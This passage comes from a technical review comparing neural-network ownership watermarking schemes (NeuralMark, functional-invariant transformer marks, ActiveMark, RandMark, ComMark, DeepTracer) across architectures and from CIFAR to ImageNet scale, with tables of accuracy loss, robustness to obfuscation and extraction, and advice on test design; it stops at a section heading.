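NeuralMark accepts a claim only if the mark equals the hash of the key and at least 88.29% of the extracted bits, or 227 of 256, match. Yao and colleagues chose this threshold so that a forged key would pass with a probability below $2^{-128}$. A threshold of about 65% would limit accidental matches to one in a million, but a forger can try many keys. The hash condition prevents the attack described in the previous section, where somebody fits a key to finished weights. Forged marks matched 49% of the bits with NeuralMark and 100% with Uchida's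 scheme. Using the mark as the filter also matters, because with a separate secret filter a forger could pick out weights whose signs match a valid hash.

The owner cannot choose the message freely because a hash function generates it. To tell 12 customers apart, the owner would add a customer identifier to the hash input, record the 12 resulting marks and compare a suspect model's bits with each. The owner would also have to train each copy separately, because the mark is embedded through the training objective.

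Yao and colleagues embedded the mark in eight convolutional networks, three vision transformers and two sizes of the language model GPT-2. They could read every bit of the mark in all 13 models. The table shows the accuracy of the 11 image classifiers on CIFAR-100, where a negative loss means that accuracy rose.

| Architecture | Unmarked | Marked | Embedding loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.24% | 68.57% | −0.33 |
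| VGG-13 | 72.71% | 71.49% | 1.22 |
| VGG-16 | 72.75% | 72.61% | 0.14 |
| GoogLeNet | 60.71% | 60.02% | 0.69 |
| ResNet-18 | 76.23% | 76.34% | −0.11 |
| ResNet-34 | 77.06% | 77.03% | 0.03 |
| WideResNet-50 | 59.67% | 58.41% | 1.26 |
| MobileNet-V3-L | 61.11% | 61.80% | −0.69 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 39.07% | 39.22% | −0.15 |
| Swin-V2-B (transformer) | 52.99% | 53.57% | −0.58 |
| Swin-V2-S (transformer) | 55.88% | 55.87% | 0.01 |

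The average accuracy loss is 0.14 points, well under the company's limit of 0.5, but VGG-13, GoogLeNet and WideResNet-50 each exceed the limit. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, which gives a standard error of 0.6 to 0.7 points for a difference at these accuracies, so even the two largest losses are within about two standard errors of zero. An owner who plans to ship a VGG-13 or a WideResNet-50 should repeat the comparison with several seeds.

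The transformers scored between 39% and 56%, while the best ResNet reached 77%. The transformer results show that the mark fits into a transformer's weights, but they are weak evidence of how much it would reduce the accuracy of a transformer good enough to sell. GPT-2 was tested on turning structured data into sentences. Its BLEU score, a standard measure of text quality, rose from 69.36 to 69.59 in the small model and fell from 68.70 to 67.73 in the medium one.

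### The same mark lasts longer in some networks

A mark can be embedded successfully in two architectures but be less durable in one of them. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned marked models on a new task, changing only the marked layers and the final classifier. When they moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, Uchida's 256-bit mark had 23 wrong bits in AlexNet and 36 in ResNet-18. The company's specification allows 25, so the scheme would pass in AlexNet and fail in ResNet-18. NeuralMark had no wrong bits in either network.

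A watermark's effect on accuracy after fine-tuning can also depend on the architecture. One scheme in the comparison writes its mark into the weights that matter most to the model. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy by 0.07 points. But after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the marked ResNet-18 scored 19.94% and the unmarked one 49.74%, a gap of almost 30 points. In AlexNet the gap was 7 points. A customer who fine-tuned the model would notice this damage long after the owner had approved it.

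### Networks that compute the same thing with different weights

NeuralMark selects weights by their position in a list, and so do most parameter watermarks. The position of a neuron has no effect on what a network computes. For two layers with the common ReLU activation between them, which replaces negative values with zero,

$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x) = (W_2 P^{-1})\,\mathrm{ReLU}(P W_1 x)$$

whenever $P$ reorders the neurons or multiplies each one by a positive number. The next layer undoes the change, so every answer stays the same. A layer of 64 neurons has about $10^{89}$ possible orders.

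The averaging in Uchida's scheme removes the effect of reordering the filters in the marked layer, but not the effect of reordering the filters in the layer before it. Reordering those filters also reorders the marked layer's input channels, and with them the 576 numbers on the list. Multiplying the shuffled list by the secret matrix gives random bits.

Honest users also change the weights in this way. Software that prepares a network for a phone often merges each normalisation layer into the convolution before it, which rescales every filter. Removing whole channels to make a network smaller shifts the positions of the remaining channels. An owner who counts only fine-tuning, pruning of single weights and quantisation as ordinary handling will miss both changes.

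Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, tested nine white-box schemes on ResNet-18, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and DenseNet after reordering and rescaling the networks and padding them with redundant channels. The networks' accuracy did not change, but the schemes' scores fell to between 38% and 63%, where chance gives about 50%. Schemes that read activations instead of weights did no better.

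Their recovery method, CANON, works on the altered network in stages:

- It runs a set of probe inputs through the network and records how strongly each channel responds.
- It groups channels that switch on and off together and whose responses are proportional, since redundant channels leave this pattern.
- It merges or drops the redundant ones and adjusts every later layer that uses them, so that the network still computes the same function. Where two branches join by addition, as in a ResNet, both must end up with the same channel order.
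- It compares each remaining channel with those of a clean reference copy and pairs the ones whose weights agree apart from order and scale.

With the reference copy, all nine schemes returned to their original scores in all four networks, usually in well under a minute. The method did not change the structure of unaltered ResNet-18 models. Jiang and colleagues describe the schemes' recovery as full and say the method works without the original model, but their figures support full recovery only for owners who have a reference copy. Without one, Uchida's mark still scored at chance level, between 43% and 60%, probably because CANON can remove the padding but cannot determine the original order. Only RIGA recovered without the reference, with scores of 90% to 99%.

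An owner normally has a reference because they keep the source model. But once a suspect model's weights match the source model's channel by channel, the match is itself strong evidence of copying, and the mark mainly adds the identity of the customer. Jiang and colleagues used only MNIST, and their main tests rewrite a network without also fine-tuning it, which would make the weights harder to pair. CANON also does not yet handle layer normalisation or attention, which transformers use, so it does not cover the architecture of most new large models.

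### Marking transformers by rewriting them

The freedom that defeats many parameter watermarks can also carry a message. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, give each customer a differently rewritten copy of the same model and use the choice of rewriting as the serial number. This needs no training. They use three kinds of change:

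- Reordering: the neurons in each feed-forward layer, and the attention heads (parallel units that each combine information from different positions in a text), can change places.
- Rescaling: the owner multiplies the parameters of a normalisation layer by some numbers and divides the weights of the neighbouring layer by the same numbers.
- Changing the query and key matrices: an attention head computes a query and a key for every word and uses only the product of the two.

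For an input $z$, with query weights $W^Q$ and key weights $W^K$, any invertible matrix $P$ leaves that product unchanged:

$$(zW^Q P)\,\big(zW^K (P^{\top})^{-1}\big)^{\top} = zW^Q\, P P^{-1}\, (W^K)^{\top} z^{\top} = zW^Q (W^K)^{\top} z^{\top}$$

Many current models encode the position of words by rotating queries and keys, which restricts $P$ to small rotations and rescalings. Enough choices remain.

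To write a message, the owner prepares 256 rewritings for each place in the network and applies the one whose number equals the next byte. To read it, the verifier applies each of the 256 rewritings at each place to the original weights and chooses the one that comes closest to the suspect's weights. The LLaMA model with 7 billion weights has 32 layers, so it holds 64 bytes at two bytes per layer, and 160 bytes with all the methods together.

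Rewriting would not change the outputs if computers used exact numbers, but with weights stored in 16 bits, rounding changes a few predictions. Fernandez and colleagues measured the share of predicted next tokens (words or pieces of words) that differed from the original model's, and checked how many watermark bytes remained readable.

| Change used for the mark | Tokens changed | Bytes correct after 3-bit quantisation | After pruning 50% | After fine-tuning |
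|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 0.20% | 72.0% (100% with slow reading) | 100% | 100% |
| Query and key matrices | 0.18% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rescaling | 0.24% | 98.1% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
| All three | 1.77% | 70.0% (99.4%) | 100% | 100% |

The faster reading uses only 100 rows of each matrix, while the slow one uses all of them and takes about 20 minutes. Most of the errors come from that shortcut, and they matter little because even 8 matching bytes out of 64 would occur by chance only about once in 100 million times. The fine-tuning column is the least certain because each row is based on a single fine-tuned model. The share of changed tokens grows with the length of the text, and for rescaling it reached 2.5% at the end of 1,024-token sequences.

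Even the slowest method took only 7.4 seconds to watermark the model with 7 billion weights and 106 seconds for one with 70 billion, on ordinary processors without a graphics card. An owner could mark 12 copies of the larger model in about 21 minutes, whereas NeuralMark would need 12 rounds of extra training.

The verifier needs both the original weights and the suspect's weights, so the check cannot be run through an online service. The owner must also keep the original safe for years, as with the additive scheme of Pagnotta and colleagues. Anyone who rewrites the model again in the same way erases the customer's number without reducing the model's quality. The owner could still show that the model is a copy, but not who leaked it. Fernandez (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, presents the method again with the same limits.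 The method therefore suits licensees who might fine-tune, prune or quantise a model but would not try to hide its origin.

A later paper, *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), builds its watermark on the product of the query and key weights, which stays the same whichever $P$ somebody applies. Reordering the channels that run through the whole model still rearranges the rows and columns of that product, so the verifier restores the original order before reading the mark.

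### Pretrained vision models

CLIP and DINOv2 turn a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it, and customers build their own classifiers or segmentation tools on top. These models have no classes of their own, so their owners cannot use a secret label as the watermark. The watermark must also survive when a customer adds a new final layer and retrains all the layers below it.

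Chistyakova and Pautov (2025), in *ActiveMark*, put the mark in the path between a middle layer and the output. The owner takes 1,000 secret pictures and gives each a random 32-bit message. A small network, the encoder, writes the message into one channel of the activations at a chosen block. The signal travels through the remaining blocks, and a second small network, the decoder, reads the message from the final embedding. The owner trains the encoder, the decoder and the later blocks together on

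$$L = \|q(x) - \tilde{q}(x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\|m - m'\|_1$$

where $q(x)$ and $\tilde{q}(x)$ are the embeddings of picture $x$ before and after marking, $m$ is the message and $m'$ is what the decoder reads. The first term keeps the model useful to customers, and the second makes the message readable.

Whether this works depends on the block chosen. In large vision models, a few activations become extremely large from a certain depth onward, and Chistyakova and Pautov propose writing the mark in the block where this starts, which is block 12 in CLIP and block 18 in DINOv2. In their tests on CLIP, the decoder recovered 93.8% of messages without errors at block 12, 48.3% at block 14, and none at blocks 1, 2, 10, 11 and 24, the last block. This pattern is too irregular to carry a block number from one architecture to another, so an owner has to search again for each model.

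A year later, *RandMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) inserted the message at the input instead. The encoder combines the message with a secret picture to which the owner has added random noise, the owner fine-tunes the whole model, and the decoder again reads the embedding. The verifier averages the bit errors over many noisy versions of the same picture. This requires only the suspect model's embeddings, whereas ActiveMark requires the verifier to alter activations inside the model. Neither method works on a service that returns only class names.

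The table gives the detection rate on DINOv2, the share of secret pictures whose message came back with few enough errors.

| Suspect model | ActiveMark | RandMark |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to classify products | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuned to segment food pictures | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 20% of weights pruned | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% of weights pruned | 0.495 | 1.00 |
| Independent: DINOv2 with registers | 0 | 0 |
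| Independent: CLIP | 0 | 0 |

ActiveMark withstood fine-tuning better than RandMark did, but RandMark was better at withstanding heavy pruning. ActiveMark's rate was 0.84 for another classification task, recognising pet breeds. On CLIP, RandMark still detected 97% of the messages after five epochs of segmentation training.

Chistyakova and Pautov suggest treating a model as a copy when at least 750 of the 1,000 pictures pass, each with up to 5 wrong bits out of 32. RandMark exactly meets this threshold after segmentation, and ActiveMark misses the heavily pruned copy. The rule is cautious, because if an independent model produced random bits, a picture would pass by accident only about once in 18,000, and even 495 passes would be very strong evidence. But the bits may not be random, depending on which independent models the owner tests. Both independent models in the table differ in design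 from the source model. An unmarked DINOv2 of the same design, fine-tuned by another customer, would be a harder test, because the marked model started from the same weights.

Two passive fingerprints designed for classifiers, ADV-TRA and IPGuard, did much worse in the same comparison. Both had a detection rate of zero after fine-tuning for segmentation. They also took more than a day to prepare, while ActiveMark took 35 minutes to embed on one graphics card. The published comparisons are less informative about how much the marks reduce performance. RandMark's CLIP model scored 0.55 on segmentation after five epochs and a model marked by randomised smoothing scored 0.46, but without the score of an unmarked CLIP, the owner cannot calculate how much embedding lowered either score.

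### Surrogates with a different architecture

A thief who trains a surrogate on a service's answers can choose any architecture. The surrogate inherits only behaviour, so this requirement applies to trigger sets and not to the parameter watermarks above. In *ComMark*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested it with a trigger that affects the whole picture. They compress training pictures as JPEG does, by splitting each picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converting the blocks into frequencies, rounding away the finest detail and converting back. The change is practically invisible, and the model learns to give every such picture the same secret label. The model also trains on cropped, blurred, noisy and otherwise altered pictures with their correct labels, so that other kinds of damage don't trigger the watermark.

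The scheme lowered accuracy by 1.53 points on traffic signs, 1.67 on CIFAR-10, 1.03 on CIFAR-100 and 0.58 on faces, averaged over five seeds. All four drops exceed the company's limit of 0.5 points.

The test across architectures used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 as the source model. The table compares ComMark with MEA-Defender and the abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues. Each cell gives the surrogate's accuracy, then its watermark success rate.

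| Surrogate | ComMark | MEA-Defender | Adi |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.12% / 98.13% | 50.94% / 95.36% | 65.13% / 72% |
| ResNet-34 | 75.59% / 92.85% | 28.50% / 90.80% | 44.66% / 34% |
| VGG-16 | 27.55% / 76.81% | 19.78% / 67.19% | 10.00% / 10% |
| AlexNet | 31.83% / 82.49% | 19.58% / 71.94% | 27.13% / 36% |

The surrogates' accuracies weaken the evidence from the success rates that ComMark passes easily from one architecture to another. Random guessing scores 10% on a ten-class task, so the VGG-16 and AlexNet surrogates are too inaccurate to sell. Only the ResNet-34 is a plausible stolen product with a different architecture, and it belongs to the same family as the source. The 88.12% accuracy in the first row is also doubtful, because it equals the source model's accuracy and the paper elsewhere gives 77.57% for a ResNet-18 surrogate with the same watermark success rate.

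A poor surrogate can also produce a high success rate for the wrong reason. All of ComMark's triggers share one label, so a broken model that gives every picture that label scores 100%. This probably happened, or something like it, on traffic signs, where one ComMark surrogate had an accuracy of 4.69% and a success rate of 100%. The owner can check by sending the same pictures without the compression. If the surrogate gives them the secret label almost as often, the success rate is not evidence of the watermark. Adi's mark does not need this check because each picture has a random label. Its 34 matches out of 100 on ResNet-34 pass the threshold of 28 calculated in the previous section for a one-in-a-million false alarm, even though ComMark's success rate is much higher, at 92.85%.

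ComMark's trigger could also cause errors in products, because phones and cameras save most photographs as JPEG files. Yang and colleagues report that JPEG compression like that of the triggers set off the mark more than 99% of the time, even when the picture was later cropped or scaled, while other kinds of damage did so at most 19% of the time. A traffic-sign classifier that receives compressed camera pictures could therefore give the secret label to ordinary signs. Testing on uncompressed pictures would not reveal this, so the owner should measure accuracy on pictures in the format customers use.

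### Other tasks and kinds of data

Because compression exists for most kinds of data, Yang and colleagues could extend the idea to seven other tasks, which covered spoken commands, city sounds, film reviews, news topics, image generation, image captions and actions in videos. They used the steps of MP3 compression for sound and of H.264 for video. For text, they deleted articles, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions and adjectives. The networks differed by task and included GPT-2, a recurrent network and a video network with three-dimensional filters.

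The watermark success rate was above 90% on every task. Accuracy fell most on video, by 4.78 points, almost ten times the company's limit. The mark was weakest after model extraction on film reviews, where the surrogate gave the secret answer to 72.7% of the triggers.

That figure means less than it would on a task with many classes, because a film review is either positive or negative and an unmarked model gave the secret answer to 48.8% of the triggers. With 100 triggers, the threshold for a one-in-a-million false-positive rate would be about 74 matches, and the surrogate would fall just short. With 200 triggers, the threshold drops to about 67%, and the owner could prove the copy. Deleting adjectives is also a risky trigger here, because words such as "dull" and "brilliant" often express the reviewer's verdict. For each new kind of data, the owner needs to measure the rate of chance matches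 and check that the trigger preserves the meaning.

### A minimal set of architectures to test

Testing every architecture is impossible, but five networks cover the structural features that caused trouble in these studies. Jiang and colleagues group convolutional networks by whether their branches join by adding signals, as in ResNet and EfficientNet, or by placing them side by side, as in InceptionV3 and DenseNet. The five networks are one from each group, a plain network, a network with depthwise filters and a transformer.

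| Network | Feature | Main risk to check |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Layers in a plain sequence | Embedding loss, which was 1.22 points with NeuralMark |
| ResNet-18 | Branches that add | Loss with triggers that blend into ordinary classes, as with EWE; loss after fine-tuning |
| DenseNet | Branches placed side by side | Reading the mark after somebody reorders or removes channels |
| MobileNet-V3 | Depthwise filters | Too few weights in a layer to hold the message |
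| ViT-B/16 | Attention and layer normalisation | Loss in a well-trained model; reading the mark after rewriting |

The owner should train each of the five networks with and without the mark, using three seeds each, for a total of 30 training runs on a small dataset such as CIFAR-100. If accuracy varies by 0.3 points between seeds, three seeds are enough to detect a loss of about half a point in any one network. The transformer should start from pretrained weights, because a ViT that reaches 39% on CIFAR-100 is a poor guide to a commercial one. The handling tests should include the export software that customers use, since it may merge or reorder layers.

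A company that ships a single architecture can skip the other four when it measures embedding loss, but not when it tests surrogates, because the thief chooses the surrogate's architecture. It should train surrogates from at least two families other than its own, and count only those whose accuracy is close enough to the source model's that somebody could sell them.

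## Moving from CIFAR to ImageNet and real-world data

The company sells a classifier with 1,000 classes, but most of the evidence on how watermarks perform across architectures comes from CIFAR-100 or smaller datasets. The size of the task affects the detection threshold, how much the watermark reduces accuracy and how well it persists, so a good result on CIFAR does not guarantee a good one on ImageNet.

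### What changes with scale

- **More classes.** Chance matches become rarer, so the owner needs fewer triggers. But the network has to keep more classes apart, and a mark that pulls two of them together disturbs more neighbours, as EWE did on CIFAR-100.
- **Larger pictures.** Customers' software usually shrinks a picture before the network receives it, and a fine trigger pattern can disappear on the way.
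- **Lower baseline accuracy.** The measurement is noisier, and a loss of one point is a larger share of what the model could do.
- **Costly training.** Owners who can't afford to train the model twice usually add the mark to a finished model and have no second run to compare it with.
- **Pretrained starting points.** Customers replace the output layer and train further on their own data. Two honest competitors may also start from the same public weights, which makes their models more alike.
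- **Uneven and private data.** Overall accuracy hides damage to rare classes, and nobody has published independent models for a private task, so the owner has to train them.

A trigger set of fixed size also makes up a smaller share of the training data as the dataset grows. A hundred triggers are 0.2% of CIFAR-10's training images but 0.008% of ImageNet's. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) reports similar dilution for text planted in a dataset to show which models trained on it. A small language model memorised a 200-token watermark less well as the training text grew to a billion tokens.

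### ImageNet in 2018

Adi and colleagues added two trigger images to every batch so that a larger dataset would not dilute the triggers. ImageNet has so many batches that each of the 100 triggers appeared about 100 times per epoch, or about 3,000 times over the whole run, compared with about 600 times on CIFAR-10.

Adi and colleagues' marked ResNet-18 gave the secret label for all 100 triggers, and the unmarked one gave it for none. Accuracy was 66.51% with the mark and 66.64% without. The loss of 0.13 points is reassuring, but with two separately trained networks and 50,000 test pictures, the 95% interval runs from a gain of about 0.5 points to a loss of about 0.7. The result therefore does not show that the mark meets the company's limit. Both networks were also slightly less accurate than other published ResNet-18s, because Adi and colleagues trained for only 30 epochs to save computing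 time.

After further training on ImageNet, the network marked by Adi and colleagues still gave the secret label for every trigger. After retraining for CIFAR-10, it gave the secret label for 24 of the 100 triggers and had it among its five best guesses for 52. On a task with 1,000 classes, 24 matches is far more than the five needed for a one-in-a-million false-positive rate. But a network retrained for CIFAR-10 has only ten outputs and cannot give most of the secret labels, so Adi and colleagues kept the original output layer and put it back for the check. This requires access to the suspect model's internals, so verification changes from black-box to white-box once a customer changes the task.

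The ImageNet experiment also covers only networks that learned the triggers from the start. On the CIFAR datasets, Adi and colleagues also added triggers to networks that were already trained. Those networks learned all the triggers too, but lost more of them in later fine-tuning than networks trained with triggers from the start, especially on CIFAR-100. An owner who has already paid for a long training run will probably want to add a watermark this way.

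### Eleven schemes on two datasets in 2021

Lukas and colleagues ran all eleven schemes on both datasets. In the tests that modify a model, the owner trained on two-thirds of the data and the attacker had the remaining third. In the model extraction tests, both had all the images.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-28-10 | ResNet-50 |
| Accuracy of the source models | 94.20% | 75.48% |
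| Training time on one GPU | 1 hour | 100 hours |
| Longest embedding time | About 20% of training time | Just over 1.6% of training time |
| Typical embedding loss | About 1 point | About 1 point; over 3 for DeepSigns |
| Queries for a useful copy trained from scratch | At least 20,000 | At least 500,000 |

The longest embedding took about 12 minutes on CIFAR-10 and more than an hour and a half on ImageNet. Its share of the training time was smaller on ImageNet because the owner stops embedding once the network has learned the watermark, and a trigger set does not grow with the dataset. However, this doesn't hold for every scheme. EWE and DeepMarks took considerably longer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. For *ArmSSL* (2026), a scheme for networks that learn from unlabelled images, embedding rose from 6.11% of the total training time on CIFAR-10 to 7.66% on ImageNet.

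A typical accuracy loss of one point is twice the company's limit. DeepMarks lost the least accuracy on both datasets. DeepSigns would have looked like an ordinary choice if tested only on CIFAR-10.

The study also reports that training the ImageNet network cost 43 dollars, at 0.43 dollars per GPU-hour. Training five marked and five unmarked networks would therefore cost 430 dollars. Cost is a weak reason to report a single run for a ResNet-50, but a much better one for large pretrained models such as CLIP.

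Lukas and colleagues call a scheme robust only if the owner can choose settings under which no tested change to the model produces an unmarked copy with accuracy within five points of the source model's. None of the eleven schemes met this standard on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the best unmarked copies lost less than one point of accuracy. On ImageNet, removing EWE's mark lowered a copy's accuracy by three points, and removing any other scheme's mark lowered it by at most two.

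The marks that survived a given change differed between the two datasets. DAWN's mark carried over to surrogates trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. In surrogates that started from a pretrained network, the Noise and Blackmarks marks survived on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. Lukas and colleagues therefore recommend testing on a small dataset, one with large images and one with many classes, and they use ImageNet for the last two. The study predates most of the schemes an owner would consider today, but its design is still the best template for a comparison.

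### Stand-in datasets

Many later papers replace ImageNet with something smaller. Each stand-in keeps one of ImageNet's difficulties and drops another.

| Dataset | Classes | Training pictures | Picture size | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 64 × 64 | Large pictures |
| Imagenette | 10 | Under 13,000 | As in ImageNet | Many classes, much data |
| ImageNet100 | 100 | Up to 130,000 | As in ImageNet | Nine-tenths of the classes |
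| CIFAR-20 (CIFAR-100 in 20 broad groups) | 20 | 50,000 | 32 × 32 | Large pictures, many classes |

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) used Tiny ImageNet as the largest test in *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*. Their triggers combine two training pictures from different classes, either by placing them in opposite corners of a larger picture or by blending them. On digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the marked networks lost at most 0.35 points of accuracy and sometimes gained. On Tiny ImageNet, all six versions lost between 0.49 and 0.56 points, right at the company's limit. The results suggest that the mark reduces accuracy more when there are more classes, but the test didn't include pictures of normal size.

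Imagenette has the opposite gap. Xiao and colleagues used it for their class-feature watermark, which puts outside pictures into an additional class. They first train the network on the ordinary data and the extra class together, then fine-tune it with

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cri}} - \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{RepS}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}^2}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cri}}$ keeps the network's predictions on ordinary images unchanged and its predictions on triggers correct. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepS}}$ sums, over the layers, the cosine similarity between the average activations for triggers and for ordinary images. The training loss subtracts this sum, so training makes the activations more alike, and a surrogate trained only on ordinary images can then learn the watermark. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}^2}$ measures how far apart the triggers lie in the directions that model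 extraction distorts most, and keeping it small holds the triggers close together in the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, adding the last two terms raised the share of triggers to which surrogates gave the secret label from 57% to 91%.

| Dataset | Unmarked | Marked | Embedding loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.55% | 93.26% | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-20 | 81.61% | 81.26% | 0.35 |
| Imagenette | 88.12% | 85.42% | 2.70 |
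| DBPedia (text) | 98.17% | 98.03% | 0.14 |
| Speech Commands (spoken words) | 97.36% | 97.02% | 0.34 |

Imagenette is the only dataset here with large pictures and the only one on which the scheme fails the company's limit. Xiao and colleagues round the loss to 2% and attribute it to the high-resolution inputs, which they say amplify the effect of mixing outside pictures into the task. That is plausible, but Imagenette also has about a quarter as many training pictures as CIFAR-10, and they used a ResNet-50 for it instead of a ResNet-18. Testing the scheme on Imagenette pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 would separate the effect of resolution from these other differences.

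The surrogates in this study scored 85% to 86% on Imagenette, about the same as the source model, which makes them good enough to sell. Of the triggers, 83% to 87% still tested positive. Xiao and colleagues count an answer as positive if it is either the secret label or one further label that triggers tend to receive after someone changes the model. The owner should choose this further label before seeing the answers, because choosing it afterwards gives an independent model an extra chance to match.

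The scheme was not tested on all of ImageNet. Finding pictures for the extra class may be harder there, since the 1,000 existing classes already cover many animals and everyday objects. Using pictures too remote from the task would not solve this, because Xiao and colleagues found that such pictures can cause false positives. They claim ownership only if a similarity score between the two sets of pictures, from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.98.

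### DeepTracer on the full ImageNet

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTracer*, did test on all 1,000 classes. Like Wen and colleagues, they make triggers out of ordinary training pictures, so that anyone who copies the model's ordinary skill also copies most of what the mark relies on. The owner proceeds as follows:

1. Run the training pictures through an unmarked network and average the features of each class.
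2. Sort these class averages into four groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and take the class nearest the centre of each group. On CIFAR-10 this gave airplane, cat, horse and truck.
3. Shrink one picture from each of the four classes to a quarter of its size and join them into one picture of normal size.
4. Label it with the class that the unmarked network finds least likely, which on CIFAR-10 was frog.
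5. Train the network on ordinary pictures and triggers together.
6. Keep only the triggers that work on the marked network and on a surrogate that the owner has trained as a rehearsal, but not on an unmarked network. Of these, keep the 2,000 on which the rehearsal surrogate is most confident.

The training objective in step 5 has three parts:

$$L = L_{pri} + \lambda_1 L_{wm} + \lambda_2\big(\lambda_3 L_{intra} + \lambda_4 L_{inter}\big)$$

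$L_{pri}$ is the loss on the ordinary task and $L_{wm}$ the loss on the triggers. The other two terms work on the output $f_i$ of the last layer for picture $i$, where $c_j$ is the average output for class $j$ and $y_i$ is the picture's label:

$$L_{intra} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|f_i - c_{y_i}\|^2, \qquad L_{inter} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_{j \neq y_i} \max\big(0,\; m - \|f_i - c_j\|\big)^2$$

The first term pulls each picture towards the average of its class, and the second pushes it at least a distance $m$ away from every other class. Since a trigger is labelled "frog", both terms move it closer to the real frogs. On CIFAR-10, surrogates gave the secret label for 82.30% of the triggers without these terms and for 94.61% with them. The filter in step 6 raised this to 98.75%.

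The ImageNet results are in the table below. Each surrogate was a ResNet-18 trained on the source model's outputs for images from COCO, a public dataset of everyday photographs.

| Source model | Unmarked accuracy | Marked accuracy | Embedding loss in points | Surrogate's accuracy | Surrogate's watermark success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.75% | 56.97% | 1.78 | 18.43% | 99.85% |
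| DenseNet-161 | 65.60% | 64.46% | 1.14 | 18.93% | 99.90% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 63.51% | 63.06% | 0.45 | 19.83% | 99.15% |

Only EfficientNet-B2 loses less accuracy than the company's limit of 0.5 points, and the upper end of its interval is about 1.1 points unless the owner compares the marked and unmarked models image by image. The baselines are also weak. The unmarked ResNet-50 is almost 17 points less accurate than the ResNet-50 source models of Lukas and colleagues, and nobody knows whether a fully trained network would lose more or less accuracy from the watermark.

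The surrogates are 39 to 46 points less accurate than their source models, far outside the five-point standard for a useful copy. Like most of the ComMark surrogates, they would have little commercial value. Still, the 99% success rates show that the mark can pass to another network through images that have little to do with ImageNet, and an owner could identify even a poor copy.

Other results in the paper suggest that better copies carry less of the mark. On CIFAR-10, five surrogates with different architectures came within five points of the source model's accuracy, and their success rates ranged from 83.45% down to 42.30%. On ImageNet, a surrogate that copied only ten classes reached 74.20% accuracy and a 27.60% success rate, while one that copied 500 classes reached 43.46% and 89.65%. All of these success rates exceed the 20% threshold that Yang and colleagues use, but 27.60% is far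 below 99%. The rehearsal surrogate in step 6 was also a ResNet-18, which favours triggers that work on that architecture. Trying other architectures did not produce a useful ImageNet copy either. The best source model, a vision transformer with 75.94% accuracy, led to a surrogate with 29.67% accuracy.

There is also less false-positive evidence on ImageNet. Unmarked ImageNet models scored 0%, but the filter removes every trigger that fools the unmarked network, which guarantees a zero on that network. The broader test, on networks trained with different data, augmentation or watermarks, used only CIFAR-10, where the highest score was 7.64%. Since thresholds differ by dataset, the owner should repeat this test on several ImageNet networks that were not used in the filtering.

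### The effect of more classes

Yang and colleagues also ran earlier schemes on both CIFAR datasets, using a small plain network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100. The table shows embedding losses in points, where negative values are gains.

| Mark | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures | 0.44 | 3.22 |
| Text pattern on pictures (Content) | −0.64 | 2.58 |
| Added noise (Noise) | −0.22 | 4.29 |
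| MEA-Defender | 0.82 | 3.98 |
| Margin-based | −3.65 | 10.39 |
| DeepTracer | −0.28 | 0.95 |

Every watermark reduces accuracy more with 100 classes, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the unmarked ResNet-18 reached only about 52% on CIFAR-100. Adi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 74.01% on the same data, and their abstract pictures lowered its accuracy by 0.34 points instead of 3.22. In the newer comparison, EWE even raised accuracy by 7.42 points, which is hard to explain unless the unmarked network was undertrained. The larger losses with more classes agree with the results on Tiny ImageNet, but an owner should not use these numbers to estimate how much accuracy a watermark will take away.

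### How far other recent schemes have gone

Recent watermarking papers can still rely on small tests. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) measured accuracy only on MNIST, where it rose slightly, and CIFAR-10, where it fell slightly. Yao and colleagues tested NeuralMark on five image datasets, but only with AlexNet and ResNet-18.

*Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) went further by marking MobileNet and DeiT, a vision transformer, on ImageNet, and by testing 1,000 copies, each with a random signature for a different user. For a company with many customers, testing many copies matters as much as testing on ImageNet, because an error rate that looks negligible for ten copies can produce several wrong accusations among a thousand.

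Pretrained models let an owner work at large scale without a large training run. Chistyakova and Pautov built ActiveMark on public pretrained weights and tested the watermark on the kind of data customers have: 18,175 product photographs in nine categories, about 200 pictures of each of 37 cat and dog breeds, and 7,118 food pictures with over 100 kinds of food outlined. These datasets are small because most of the learning happened in pretraining. The realistic test for pretrained models therefore uses a large source model and many small customer datasets.

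### Picture size and medical scans

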